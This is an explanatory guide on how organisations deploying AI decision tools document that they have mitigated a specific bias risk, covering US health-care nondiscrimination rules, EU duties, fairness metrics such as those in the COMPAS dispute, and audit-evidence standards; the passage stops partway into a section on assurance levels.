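# Evidence that a deployer has mitigated a specific bias risk: model cards, bias audits, production reviews and vendor assurances

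## What a deployer has to show and what it can show it with

Many organisations buy software to help them make decisions about people. Hospitals use it to identify patients at risk, employers to sort job applications, insurers to set prices, and police forces to search for suspects by matching faces. An organisation that uses an AI tool to make or inform decisions about people is a deployer, and the company that builds or sells the tool is the vendor. Such a tool can work less well for some groups than for others, and the deployer is the one that turns its output into a decision. A deployer may therefore have to show a regulator, a court or its own board that it found a risk of discrimination and reduced it, even though another company wrote the software and may keep its workings secret.

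A deployer has to show that it has mitigated a specific bias risk, which is a narrower claim than that the tool is fair. A specific risk is a named harm to a named group from a particular use of a particular tool. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that scores patients on how likely they are to be readmitted within a month of discharge, and its nurses phone the patients with high scores. One specific risk is that disabled patients who need a call score too low to get one. A mitigation is a change to the tool, or to how staff use it, that aims to reduce such a risk. The hospital might lower the cut-off for a call, or have a nurse review low scores before patients go home. Evidence about the hospital's other software, or about how the same tool scores women, does not show whether disabled patients now get the calls they need.

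### Four kinds of material

The hospital's file on this score might hold four kinds of document. The least detailed is a general attestation, in which a vendor states that its tool is unbiased without naming a use, group, measure or test. An example is a line in the sales contract that reads "our models are fair and free of bias". The claim could be true, but the hospital can't check it from the statement alone.

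A model card is a short document setting out a model's intended use, test data, results by group and known limits. For the readmission score, it might record that the vendor tested the model on adults from eleven hospitals and broke the results down by sex and age band. If the card has no row for disability, the hospital at least knows that the score's performance for disabled patients is still an open question. US health care has had a compulsory version. According to Nonalgorithmic's health-AI blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), federally certified health-record software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes" since January 2025. These cover who built and funded the tool, its intended population, training data, validation, known risks and maintenance plan.

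An internal bias audit is a planned test, run by or for the deployer, of whether the tool's results differ between groups. The hospital could run the score over last year's discharges, pick out the patients who came back within a month, and count how many the score would have flagged. If it flags 70% of those without a disability and 50% of those with one, the hospital has found a gap among its own patients. But no nurse has acted on these scores, so the audit cannot show who would have received a call.

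That takes a production review, which examines decisions made with the tool in live use and what followed from them. Here the hospital would collect six months of scores, nurses' calls, their overrides of the score, and readmissions, and compare the groups at each step. It might find that experienced nurses had been calling the disabled patients whom the score missed, or that they had been skipping patients with speech impairments whom the score had correctly flagged.

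Live decisions can reveal things that no document written before launch could contain. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, AI tools help decide whether Medicare will approve a treatment in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained records from the pilot through a lawsuit. Nonalgorithmic reports from them that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the approved share was 84% after human clinical review. Reviewers had approved more than half of the requests the AI did not. These totals combine all patients, so they help in judging how far to trust the AI's first answer, but they can't be used to tell whether one group fared worse. A production review has to break decisions down by group to be evidence about a bias risk.

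### The duty in US health care

American health care is a good main example because one short regulation makes the deployer responsible for both finding the risk and reducing it. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-insurance law, forbids discrimination on grounds of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its current rules under Section 1557 in May 2024. One of them, 45 CFR 92.210, covers "patient care decision support tools" (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024).

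The main class of "covered entity" is anyone who receives financial assistance from the department, which can include hospitals, doctors' practices, nursing homes and health insurers. A tool is any method or technology, automated or not, that a covered entity uses to support clinical decision-making, so paper flowcharts and neural networks both count. The rules do not apply to employment practices, so a hospital's CV-screening software falls under other laws.

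Section 92.210 has three paragraphs. Paragraph (a) flatly prohibits a covered entity from discriminating through its use of these tools. Paragraph (b) creates "an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify uses of tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Paragraph (c) requires reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination from "each" tool identified. A hospital with twelve such tools must make reasonable efforts for each one, and it is hard to see how a general policy on responsible AI would satisfy that requirement. Because the duty to identify is ongoing, a search in the year of purchase is not enough.

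Whether paragraph (b) covers a tool depends on what the tool's inputs measure. It plainly covers a score that uses a patient's age or sex. A score that uses postcode and past medical spending may produce a racial gap without measuring race. On a plain reading, paragraphs (b) and (c) do not cover that score, but the prohibition in (a) does. A hospital could therefore search its software for fields labelled "race", find none, satisfy the duty to identify, and still be using a tool that discriminates.

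The regulation does not define "reasonable efforts". The HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces it, explained its approach in a letter to the health sector dated 10 January 2025, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*. The Office listed measures that might count as reasonable efforts, but did not require any particular step for finding or reducing a risk.

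To identify a risk, a covered entity might read the Office's discussion, in the 2024 rule, of tools with known problems, such as those that assess heart failure, cancer, lung function and blood oxygen. It might search peer-reviewed medical journals and the publications of professional and hospital associations. It might also use or create a registry of AI tools, including an internal one that records what the organisation is running and where. Finally, it might ask vendors which variables go into their products. For example, a vendor can give a checkable answer about whether a model takes recorded race as an input, which a general attestation does not include. The Office suggested that purchasing staff could routinely ask vendors for this information, and that a written policy could favour vendors who provide it.

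If the vendor will not say, the Office suggests having technical staff check before the tool goes live whether its output changes with the recorded race, sex, age or disability. This small internal bias audit catches a tool that uses the trait directly, but it would miss the postcode-and-spending score.

When the Office judges whether an entity made reasonable efforts to identify a risk, it decides case by case and may consider, among other things:

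- the entity's size and resources, so that a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer has more to do than a small practice;
- the information available when it used the tool, and whether that information gave notice of a possible problem;
- whether it used the tool as the developer intended and regulators approved, or adapted it;
- whether the developer had given it product information about potential discrimination, or it had found out for itself that the inputs include a protected trait;
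- whether it has a method for evaluating the tools it adopts.

Two of these count against a deployer that prefers not to know about a risk. The Office could argue that published research counts as available information even if nobody at the hospital has read it, since it lists a literature search among the reasonable steps. Customisation matters because it makes the vendor's documents less applicable. A hospital that changes the cut-off on its readmission score, or applies the score to children when the vendor tested it on adults, can no longer rely on a model card that describes a different cut-off or patient group.

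The list for mitigation is longer. Some entries produce evidence about results: auditing a tool's performance in "real world" scenarios, monitoring its effects, keeping a registry of tools that pose a risk, and reviewing the decisions those tools have already informed. Others are working arrangements, such as written policies, staff training, a route for complaints, and disclosure to patients. Staff overrides belong to both groups. The Office had in mind a qualified professional who can reverse a tool's decision and report it, and a log of those reversals, broken down by patient group, can be used in a production review. The letter then applies the list to two known cases, the pulse oximeter and a kidney-function equation that adjusts for race.

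Vendor information is listed as a way to find a risk, but not as a way to reduce one. This fits the letter, where the Office contrasts its own concern, how providers use the tools, with that of agencies that regulate the tools themselves. A vendor may well have improved its model, and that may help, but paragraph (c) concerns the covered entity's own effort.

According to the Office, the standard for mitigation also depends on circumstances such as the context of use, the steps the provider took to understand the risk, the provider's size and how it handles complaints. The Office added that using race as an input may draw closer scrutiny than using age, which more often has a clinical reason and may not require extensive mitigation.

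A covered entity must be able to produce all this on request. Under the 2024 rules, if it fails to give the Office timely, complete and accurate information, the Office may find it non-compliant on that ground after trying for a voluntary resolution. The Office may then begin proceedings that can end in the loss of federal funds. Ahead of the May 2025 compliance date, the American College of Radiology told its members that documentation was "required or advised".

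### Where the rule and the letter stand in late 2026

Section 92.210 is in force. Its prohibition took effect on 5 July 2024, and its duties to identify and mitigate took effect on 1 May 2025. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi vacated parts of the 2024 rules in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, but only so far as they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. The official notice of the decision, published in the Federal Register in June 2026, lists the affected provisions. Section 92.210 is not among them, and the notice states that the other provisions remain in force. HHS said the same day that it would continue to enforce the protections on race, colour, national origin, age and disability, along with the aspects of sex discrimination that the court left in place. The regulation's text was unchanged in July 2026.

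The letter carries less weight because it is non-binding guidance, signed by a director who served under the previous administration. The Office withdrew or disavowed a batch of older documents in January 2026, but its notice, *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192* (HHS Office for Civil Rights, 2026), does not list the AI letter. That omission is not an endorsement, and there is no public sign that the present leadership relies on the letter. In 2025 the radiologists' college said that the removal of several online compliance resources and a reorganisation of the department had made enforcement intentions "less clear". The letter remains the most detailed account of what the enforcing office once thought reasonable, so a hospital can sensibly use it as a checklist, but not as a safe harbour.

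One of the letter's methods will soon get harder because of a deregulatory rule that the department's health-technology office issued in October 2026, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). Nonalgorithmic reports that on 28 December the rule will remove the 31 compulsory source attributes that make up the model cards, along with the requirement that developers of certified software apply risk management to their predictive tools. The office argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public commenters opposed the removal, some arguing that the real readers were hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams. The nondiscrimination rule puts its duties on the hospital, not the vendor. A hospital that wants a model card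 on file will have to ask for one in the purchase contract.

### Duties elsewhere

Requirements outside health care are patchier, and in the United States they have been cut back. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required deployers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing, and to carry out impact assessments. The state replaced the Act in May 2026, before those duties took effect, and the new law contains neither duty. New York City still requires employers to obtain a bias audit of certain hiring tools, and New York State's insurance regulator expects insurers to take responsibility for the models they buy.

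The European Union's AI Act gives deployers more duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit, insurance and policing. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, assign human oversight to competent people, ensure that input data under their control are relevant and sufficiently representative, monitor the system in operation, and keep its logs for at least six months. Article 27 also requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must name the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific risks of harm to them, which comes close to requiring deployers to state a specific bias risk in writing.

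The Act as adopted in 2024 applied both articles from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for these uses until as late as 2 December 2027, so a deployer should check the consolidated text for the current date. British public bodies have a separate, older duty to have due regard to equality in everything they do, including with software they buy.

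### Reasonable steps and discriminatory results

Most of these provisions regulate process. The deployer must look for bias, record what it finds and respond sensibly, but it can comply and still end up with a tool that treats a group worse. Liability for outcome starts from the result, and good intentions are at best part of the defence. In American law, its main form is disparate-impact liability. Hontos, Sullivan and Gillespie (2025) explain in a law-firm note that this covers conduct with the "effect of" discriminating against a protected group, in contrast to intentional discrimination.

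An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to abandon disparate-impact liability wherever possible. Agencies have carried this out mainly under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025) removed disparate-impact liability from that department's Title VI regulations in December 2025. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) followed in June, and the health department did so in July, with immediate effect. The Supreme Court had already ruled in 2001 that individuals could not bring such claims under Title VI. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, concludes that people with a race-based disparate-impact claim against a funded organisation are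 now "effectively without recourse" under that statute.

The retreat is limited. LeadingAge points out that the health department's change applies only to Title VI and that other statutes, such as the Fair Housing Act, still recognise disparate impact. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which governs employment, also recognises it, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it over hiring tools. European equality law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination, which requires no proof of intent. Section 92.210 was not part of the July rule, but Section 1557 takes its ground of race from Title VI. It is therefore unclear how hard the Office for Civil Rights would now pursue a racial disparity with no sign of intent under the prohibition in paragraph (a). The duties in (b) and (c) are less affected by that uncertainty because they require efforts, and a deployer can breach them without any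 proof of a discriminatory result.

Measurements also remain relevant after the change. HHS said in July that it would still consider statistical disparities, together with other evidence, in deciding whether discrimination was intentional. It also criticised the old provisions for encouraging "racial balancing", which suggests that some mitigations may themselves create legal risk. A hospital that closes a racial gap by giving one race a different cut-off is intentionally treating patients differently by race, the conduct Title VI enforcement now concentrates on. Replacing a faulty input, or having a clinician review every low score, does not raise the same problem.

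To meet a duty of process, a deployer needs dated documents, such as its question to the vendor and the reply, the literature search, the audit plan, and the minutes recording the choice of a mitigation and the reasons for it. To answer a claim of liability over outcomes, it needs figures on what happened to people, and of the four kinds of material only a production review supplies them directly. A production review can serve both purposes, but it also gives the deployer knowledge of any problem it finds. If the hospital measures a gap for disabled patients in March and has changed nothing by September, the review is proof that it had notice.

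## Writing down the specific risk

The worry that "the tool might be biased" is reasonable but too vague for any test to settle. An analyst might compare men with women and find no gap, while the colleague who raised the worry was thinking of older patients. Even if they agree on the group, they may disagree about how large a gap matters. So before gathering evidence, a deployer needs to state the claim that the evidence must support.

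Suppose a hospital buys a tool that flags patients for extra care, meaning a dedicated nurse and longer appointments. Some of its doctors suspect that the tool overlooks Black patients. The hospital can turn that suspicion into a claim by settling seven things.

| Part of the claim | The hospital's entry | Why the claim needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | The flagging tool, version 3.2, at the current cut-off | An update or a new cut-off can change who gets a flag |
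| Decision | Whether to flag an adult patient for extra care | The same score may feed other decisions, with other effects |
| Group | Black patients, compared with white patients | A single figure for all minorities can hide a gap for one |
| Harm | Black patients with high need miss extra care that equally ill white patients get | The harm determines which of the tool's errors matter |
| Measure | Sensitivity: of the patients with high need, the share the tool flags | Two measures can give opposite answers on the same data |
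| Tolerance | 5 percentage points | Without a limit, anyone can call any gap small |
| Period | Six months of live use | Patients, staff and software change |

The full claim is: "Over six months of use, among adults with high need, version 3.2 flags Black patients at a rate no more than 5 percentage points below the rate for white patients." It would be false if the rate for Black patients were 8 points lower.

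According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), written from inside an auditing company, almost all of the 74 or more existing catalogues of AI risks name a risk without showing how to test for it. Its worked example concerns leaks of personal data, but the steps also apply to bias. They are to name the risk, pick one way it arises, run a test that provokes it, compute a rate, and compare that rate with the method's severity bands. In published tests, an older OpenAI model revealed email addresses from its prompt in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of a leak, 51% after one example and 84% after three. The average, 45%, would have hidden this sharp increase. Similarly, a hospital that pools Black patients with every other minority group and reports one reassuring figure could hide a bias against Black patients.

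### From the tool's output to the harm

A flag helps a patient only if someone acts on it, so the hospital has to trace the path from the tool's output to the harm and note who controls each step. The tool processes each patient's record overnight and produces a score. The hospital chose the cut-off that turns the score into a flag. In the morning, a nurse works through the flagged names and offers places, and some patients accept.

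Black patients could miss out on extra care at any step in this process. The tool may score them too low, or the nurse may reach only people who can answer the phone during working hours. The hospital also needs to trace what happens to patients whose records are too thin for the tool to score. If nobody looks at those patients, they go without extra care, as patients with low scores do, so the hospital decides to count them as unflagged.

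Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) show in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* how much of such a path a vendor's own assessment can leave out. They describe a pre-launch assessment of a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. They drew the process as a network, with a point for each piece of information and an arrow for each step that turns one piece into another. Their sources were the vendor's documents, a demonstration, and interviews with the vendor's staff, the municipality's staff and two people who had encountered the tool as job candidates.

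The tool interviews candidates by chat, and a separate module then translates each answer and scores it in isolation from the others. That design removes many cues to a candidate's background, and the vendor's statistical tests detected no bias by gender or ethnicity in the most used set of scoring models. In some cases, though, the vendor passes the scoring to outside human assessors, who read the whole interview and so see far more of those cues. Recruiters could not tell from their screens whether a model or a person had produced a score. They also could not edit the scores, so a busy recruiter would find it much easier to accept the ranked list than to challenge it.

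Brännström and colleagues found that the vendor's risk assessment focused on properties of the model, such as its accuracy and fairness measurements. The vendor's tests and risk management did not fully address the human scoring or the danger that recruiters would defer to the ranking. The vendor had said the tool was intended to support recruiters, who would make the decisions themselves, and this left much of the remaining risk with the municipality.

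The municipality could also have used the same software in very different ways. The tool could screen out some candidates at the start, after which its scores would not be used again. It could provide a second opinion alongside recruiters' own assessments of video interviews, with no rule for weighing the two. Or it could replace the video interviews, leaving recruiters to choose from a shortlist that the tool alone had drawn up. A biased score would do different damage in each arrangement, so each needs its own claim even though the vendor, tool and version are the same.

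A diagram of this kind shows where bias could enter, but not that it did. The study covers one municipality and reports more on the method than on the findings. Brännström also co-owns the auditing firm that carried out the assessment. Still, the untested human fallback is a clear gap, and a deployer can look for it in any vendor's file. Three months later, the municipality had added formal checkpoints and new documentation routines to its hiring.

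Tracing the path shows that the invented hospital's claim covers only the steps up to the flag. If the hospital wants to know whether nurses offer places evenly, it needs a second claim about offers, with its own measure and tolerance.

### Choosing the measure

Four measures come up most often. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable result. Sensitivity is the share of people who should be flagged that the tool does flag, and the false negative rate is the share it misses. The false positive rate is the share of people who should not be flagged that the tool flags anyway. A score is calibrated if it means the same thing for every group, so that, for example, Black and white patients who score 8 are equally likely to be ill.

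The choice of fairness metric depends on which error does the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that triggers a second look, where the danger is missing someone. For detention, it suggests equal false positive rates, because a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. A clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold must be calibrated to be usable. Selection rates suit hiring and admissions, where law or policy may favour equal proportions, and hiring audits use them to calculate the impact ratio.

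The hospital's tool is a screening test, and the harm falls on high-need patients it fails to flag. The relevant measure is therefore sensitivity, the share of high-need patients who are flagged. Equal selection rates would be the wrong goal if Black patients were sicker on average, because the tool could flag 10% of each group and still miss far more of the Black patients who need help.

The dispute over COMPAS shows what happens when nobody decides on the measure in advance. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It runs from 1 to 10, and its developer, Northpointe, labels 1 to 4 as low risk. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked which defendants had new arrests within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts behind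 these figures, which treat every score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share labelled higher risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share labelled higher risk (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those who reoffended, share labelled low risk (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those labelled higher risk, share who reoffended (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

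ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that Black and white defendants with a higher-risk label reoffended at nearly the same rate, as the last row shows. Both described the data correctly.

They could hardly have agreed, because the measures are tied together by arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that for any group

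false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

where p is the base rate, the share of the group that actually reoffends, and PPV is the positive predictive value. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 60% and a PPV of 60% in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 300 of them and, to keep the PPV at 60%, another 200 people wrongly, which is 40% of the 500 who did not reoffend. In the second group 400 reoffend. The tool flags 240 of them and 160 others, or 27% of the 600 who did not. The tool treats the two groups identically on two measures, and the false positive rates still come apart. In the Broward data the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a score with equal predictive values had to have unequal error rates of one kind or the other.

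The arithmetic does not show which measure a court ought to prefer. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and examines what unequal errors do when a high score brings a harsher penalty. On the other side, *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One reason for doubt is that the rate depends on the make-up of the group as well as on the tool. If more of the people in a group who never reoffend have long criminal records, a score that treats every record alike will wrongly flag more of them. I find no neutral way to settle this, and a deployer need not settle it in general. -- 

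It only has to decide which error does the harm in its own use of the tool.

Published decision diagrams can help with the choice, but it still requires judgement. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that how people frame a problem affects which measure they pick, and suggests that Northpointe's designers and ProPublica's journalists may have started from different perspectives. According to *Fairness Metrics* (2020), a tool can have equal sensitivity and equal predictive value across groups with different base rates only if their false positive rates differ. The hospital's choice therefore means more unnecessary flags in one group. An unnecessary flag takes some of a nurse's time, so the hospital can accept the difference and record why.

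The claim also has to specify which people it covers and how long they are followed. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica handled the follow-up period when building its data set. The error raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% and distorted the predictive values, but it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates.

Testing every measure would not solve the problem. Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair, because whenever the two groups' data differ, the model fails some further criterion. Many of those further criteria would have no practical meaning for a patient, but the result is still a good reason to make a narrow claim and avoid the word "fair".

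### What the tool predicts

A sensitivity figure is only as good as the definition of the people the tool should flag. A hospital that took this definition from the vendor could repeat the error that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues exposed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They studied a commercial score that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for a care-management programme, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

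The score did not use race, and it predicted the cost of a patient's care in the following year, as its maker intended. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, that care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so anyone who checked calibration against cost would have passed the tool.

Black patients at the 97th percentile were sicker, however, with an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they faced more barriers to getting care. A model that predicted spending accurately therefore understated their need. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups at the cut-off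 were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors corrected little of this bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked patients at random at each score level. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic illness at each level would have raised the share to 26.9%. A deployer that cites "a clinician makes the final decision" as its safeguard should expect someone to ask for figures like these.

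The finding came from one hospital, but Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed it on national data for more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. Changing the target may not be enough, since *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to examine how the choice of inputs matters when the target stands in for need.

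A deployer can ask a vendor whether the prediction target is "an appropriate proxy for patient health care outcomes or needs", in the wording of *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*. Checking this doesn't require a huge data set. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible targets, using a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients.

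The invented hospital therefore writes its own definition. A patient has high need if a clinician, reading the record without seeing the score, finds that the patient meets the programme's written medical criteria, which do not include spending. Patients who see doctors less have less in their records, so the criteria use blood pressure and laboratory results as well as diagnoses. The criteria will still miss some illness that nobody has tested for, and the hospital notes this limit beside the claim.

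### Setting the tolerance before the test

The tolerance is the largest difference between groups that the deployer has said in advance it will accept. Choosing it means deciding how much unequal harm to accept, so the decision belongs to someone who answers for that harm. In the hospital this is the clinical safety committee, chaired by the medical director. It hears from Black patients, the doctors who run the programme and a lawyer. An analyst advises on how many patients a test would need, because smaller gaps take more patients to detect. The vendor and the purchasing team don't get a vote, because they have an interest in defending the product and the decision to buy it.

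The committee first works out how a gap would affect patients. With a gap of 5 points, ten of every 200 Black patients with high need miss a flag they would have received at the white patients' rate. The committee judges that any larger gap would require action. Another hospital, screening for a more dangerous condition, might set the limit at two points. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also vary their limits by harm. They give a model their worst rating if it reveals personal data from its training in at least 30% of trials. The threshold rises to 60% for data the user entered, because that user has some awareness of the exposure.

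The five-point limit is the hospital's own and gives it no legal protection, because Section 1557's prohibition on discrimination contains no numerical allowance. The limit also does not measure how well the tool works overall, since a tool that flagged only a fifth of the high-need patients in each group would meet it. The hospital could close a gap by missing more white patients, so the committee adds a condition that sensitivity for white patients must not fall.

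All this has to be written down before anyone sees a result. A team that finds a gap of seven points will be tempted to decide that a limit of eight was always reasonable, and may sincerely believe it. It will also be tempted to change the measure. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses COMPAS to show that analysts can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data when nobody has specified the criteria and thresholds. It proposes treating an audit as a test, under uncertainty, of whether a system breaks a stated limit.

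The committee signs and dates the claim, the definition of high need and the reasons for the 5-point limit before the analyst pulls the data. If the committee later decides that the limit was too loose or too strict, it can set a new one for the next six months. The old limit stays in the file, and the hospital reports the first result against it.

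## How to weigh a piece of evidence

Once its claim is signed, the hospital can start collecting relevant documents. Suppose the first is a short report from a consultancy that the vendor hired to test the flagging tool. The consultancy ran version 3.0 on past patients at two other hospitals. The tool flagged 43 of 60 high-need Black patients (72% sensitivity) and 175 of 240 high-need white patients (73%). That gap is well within the hospital's 5-point limit. The report is more specific than a general attestation because it identifies a group, a measure and a test, but the hospital still has to decide how much the report should count.

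### Five questions for any document

The hospital can put the same five questions to this report and to anything else in the file:

- Does it concern this risk and this use of the tool?
- Could the test have come out badly?
- Who produced it, and with what interest and access?
- Is the sample large enough?
- Does it describe the version now in use?

The report looks relevant because it compares the right groups on the right measure, but the hospital needs to know how the consultancy decided who had high need. If it counted the patients who went on to cost the most, it repeated the error that Obermeyer and colleagues found, and the 72% applies to those patients rather than to the ones with the highest need. The hospital also needs to know which cut-off the consultancy used.

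The consultancy ran a real risk of having to report a failure if it fixed the patients, the measure and the limit before it had a result, but very little risk if it tried several cut-offs and wrote up the most flattering one. A contract that lets the vendor withhold an unfavourable report has much the same effect, because customers then see only the passes. The hospital should ask for the dated test plan and ask whether the vendor commissioned any other tests.

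The vendor paid for the report and wants to keep its customers, and the consultancy may want more work from the vendor. The consultancy may have run the tool itself or only received a spreadsheet of scores prepared by the vendor, in which case it could check the vendor's arithmetic but not the tool.

The sample of Black patients is small. If the tool had missed three more of the 60, which could easily happen by chance alone, its sensitivity for them would have been 67% and the gap would have exceeded the limit.

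Finally, the hospital runs version 3.2, but the result is for version 3.0. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which is about audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI, warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. It recommends that findings state the conditions under which they are valid and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. The hospital can ask the vendor what changed between 3.0 and 3.2. The old result probably still applies if the update only rearranged the screen, but it may not if the vendor retrained the model.

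### The likelihood ratio

A single quantity, the likelihood ratio, expresses how far a document should move someone who is undecided about the claim. It is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false

The reader starts with some degree of belief, stated as odds. Odds of 3 to 1 mean that the claim is three times as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 75%. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

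prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

Suppose the hospital's committee thinks its claim is as likely to be true as false, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. It commissions a carefully planned audit, which has an 80% chance of finding a gap within the limit if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The tool passes. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 20 = 4, so the posterior odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A more sceptical member who started at 1 to 3 ends at 4 to 3, or 57%. The pass supports the claim only because a failure would have counted against it. If the tool had failed, the ratio would have been 20 ÷ 80, and the committee's odds would have fallen to 1 to 4.

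Suppose instead that the vendor commissioned ten such audits, each on a separate sample, and forwarded one that passed. If the claim is false, the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the claim is true, the chance is practically 100%. The hospital asks about other tests because the ratio falls from 4 to about 1.1 even though the report the committee receives is identical.

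A general attestation is also weak evidence. A vendor with an unbiased tool would put "free of bias" in its contract with the hospital, and a vendor with a biased tool very probably would too, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. The second vendor need not be lying, because a company that has never looked for a gap can sincerely believe there is none. A vendor's refusal to sign might be more informative, although cautious lawyers can also be the reason.

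The committee will rarely know these probabilities. If the claim is false, the gap could be 6 points or 20, and an audit is far more likely to catch the larger one. The committee can still use the ratio without exact figures by asking whether it would probably have received the same document if the tool were missing Black patients.

### What auditors count as good evidence

Auditors of company accounts have a similar problem when they decide which documents support a company's assertions about itself. Accounting standards offer well-tested rules for sorting strong documents from weak ones, though no law requires a hospital to apply them to a claim about bias.

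The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, requires auditors in *AS 1105: Audit Evidence* to obtain evidence that is both sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and auditors need more of it when the risk of a serious error is higher. Appropriateness is the quality of evidence, meaning its relevance and reliability. Relevance depends partly on when a test is done and how finely it breaks down the information. More evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, so if a vendor's brochures are weak evidence, collecting more of them doesn't help.

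The PCAOB gives general rules for judging how reliable evidence is. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it alone. Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than second-hand evidence, and originals are more reliable than copies. Asking the company's own staff is never enough by itself to show that a safeguard works. When the hospital assesses the vendor's assertions, the vendor is "the company", so a call with its fairness team is not enough by itself. The hospital managers' own assurances carry the same low weight when a regulator assesses the hospital.

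A recent addition to the standard covers a situation much like that of the consultancy's report. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, auditors who receive electronic information that a company obtained from an outside source must understand where it came from and how the company handled it (PCAOB, 2025). They must also test whether the company altered it, or test the company's controls over it. A hospital that receives the consultancy's report from the vendor could ask the consultancy for a copy directly and compare the two.

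The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) writes the standards for audits of public programmes. These audits often examine how well a service works, which makes them closer to a bias review. GAO's requirements for evidence add validity, the extent to which evidence represents what it purports to represent. Medical spending is not a valid measure of illness, even if the accounts are accurate. GAO also treats what people say as a separate type of evidence, and considers it more reliable when they can speak freely, know the matter directly and have no bias. Nurses' accounts of how they use the flag will be more reliable if their manager is out of the room. Watching them work also has a weakness, because, as the PCAOB points out, people may do a task differently when they know that someone is observing them.

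The PCAOB defines evidence to include information that contradicts management as well as information that supports it. So a complaint from a patient who should have been flagged belongs in the hospital's file alongside the consultancy's report. When two sources disagree, auditors must do more work to resolve the conflict.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is revising ISA 500, the international counterpart of AS 1105. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would strengthen the requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. The board is taking comments until 15 December 2026.

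### Reasonable and limited assurance

Two outside reviewers can both report favourably after doing very different amounts of work, so accountants state a level of assurance. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which covers assurance on subjects other than past financial results, distinguishes two levels by the risk that the reviewer endorses a materially wrong statement.

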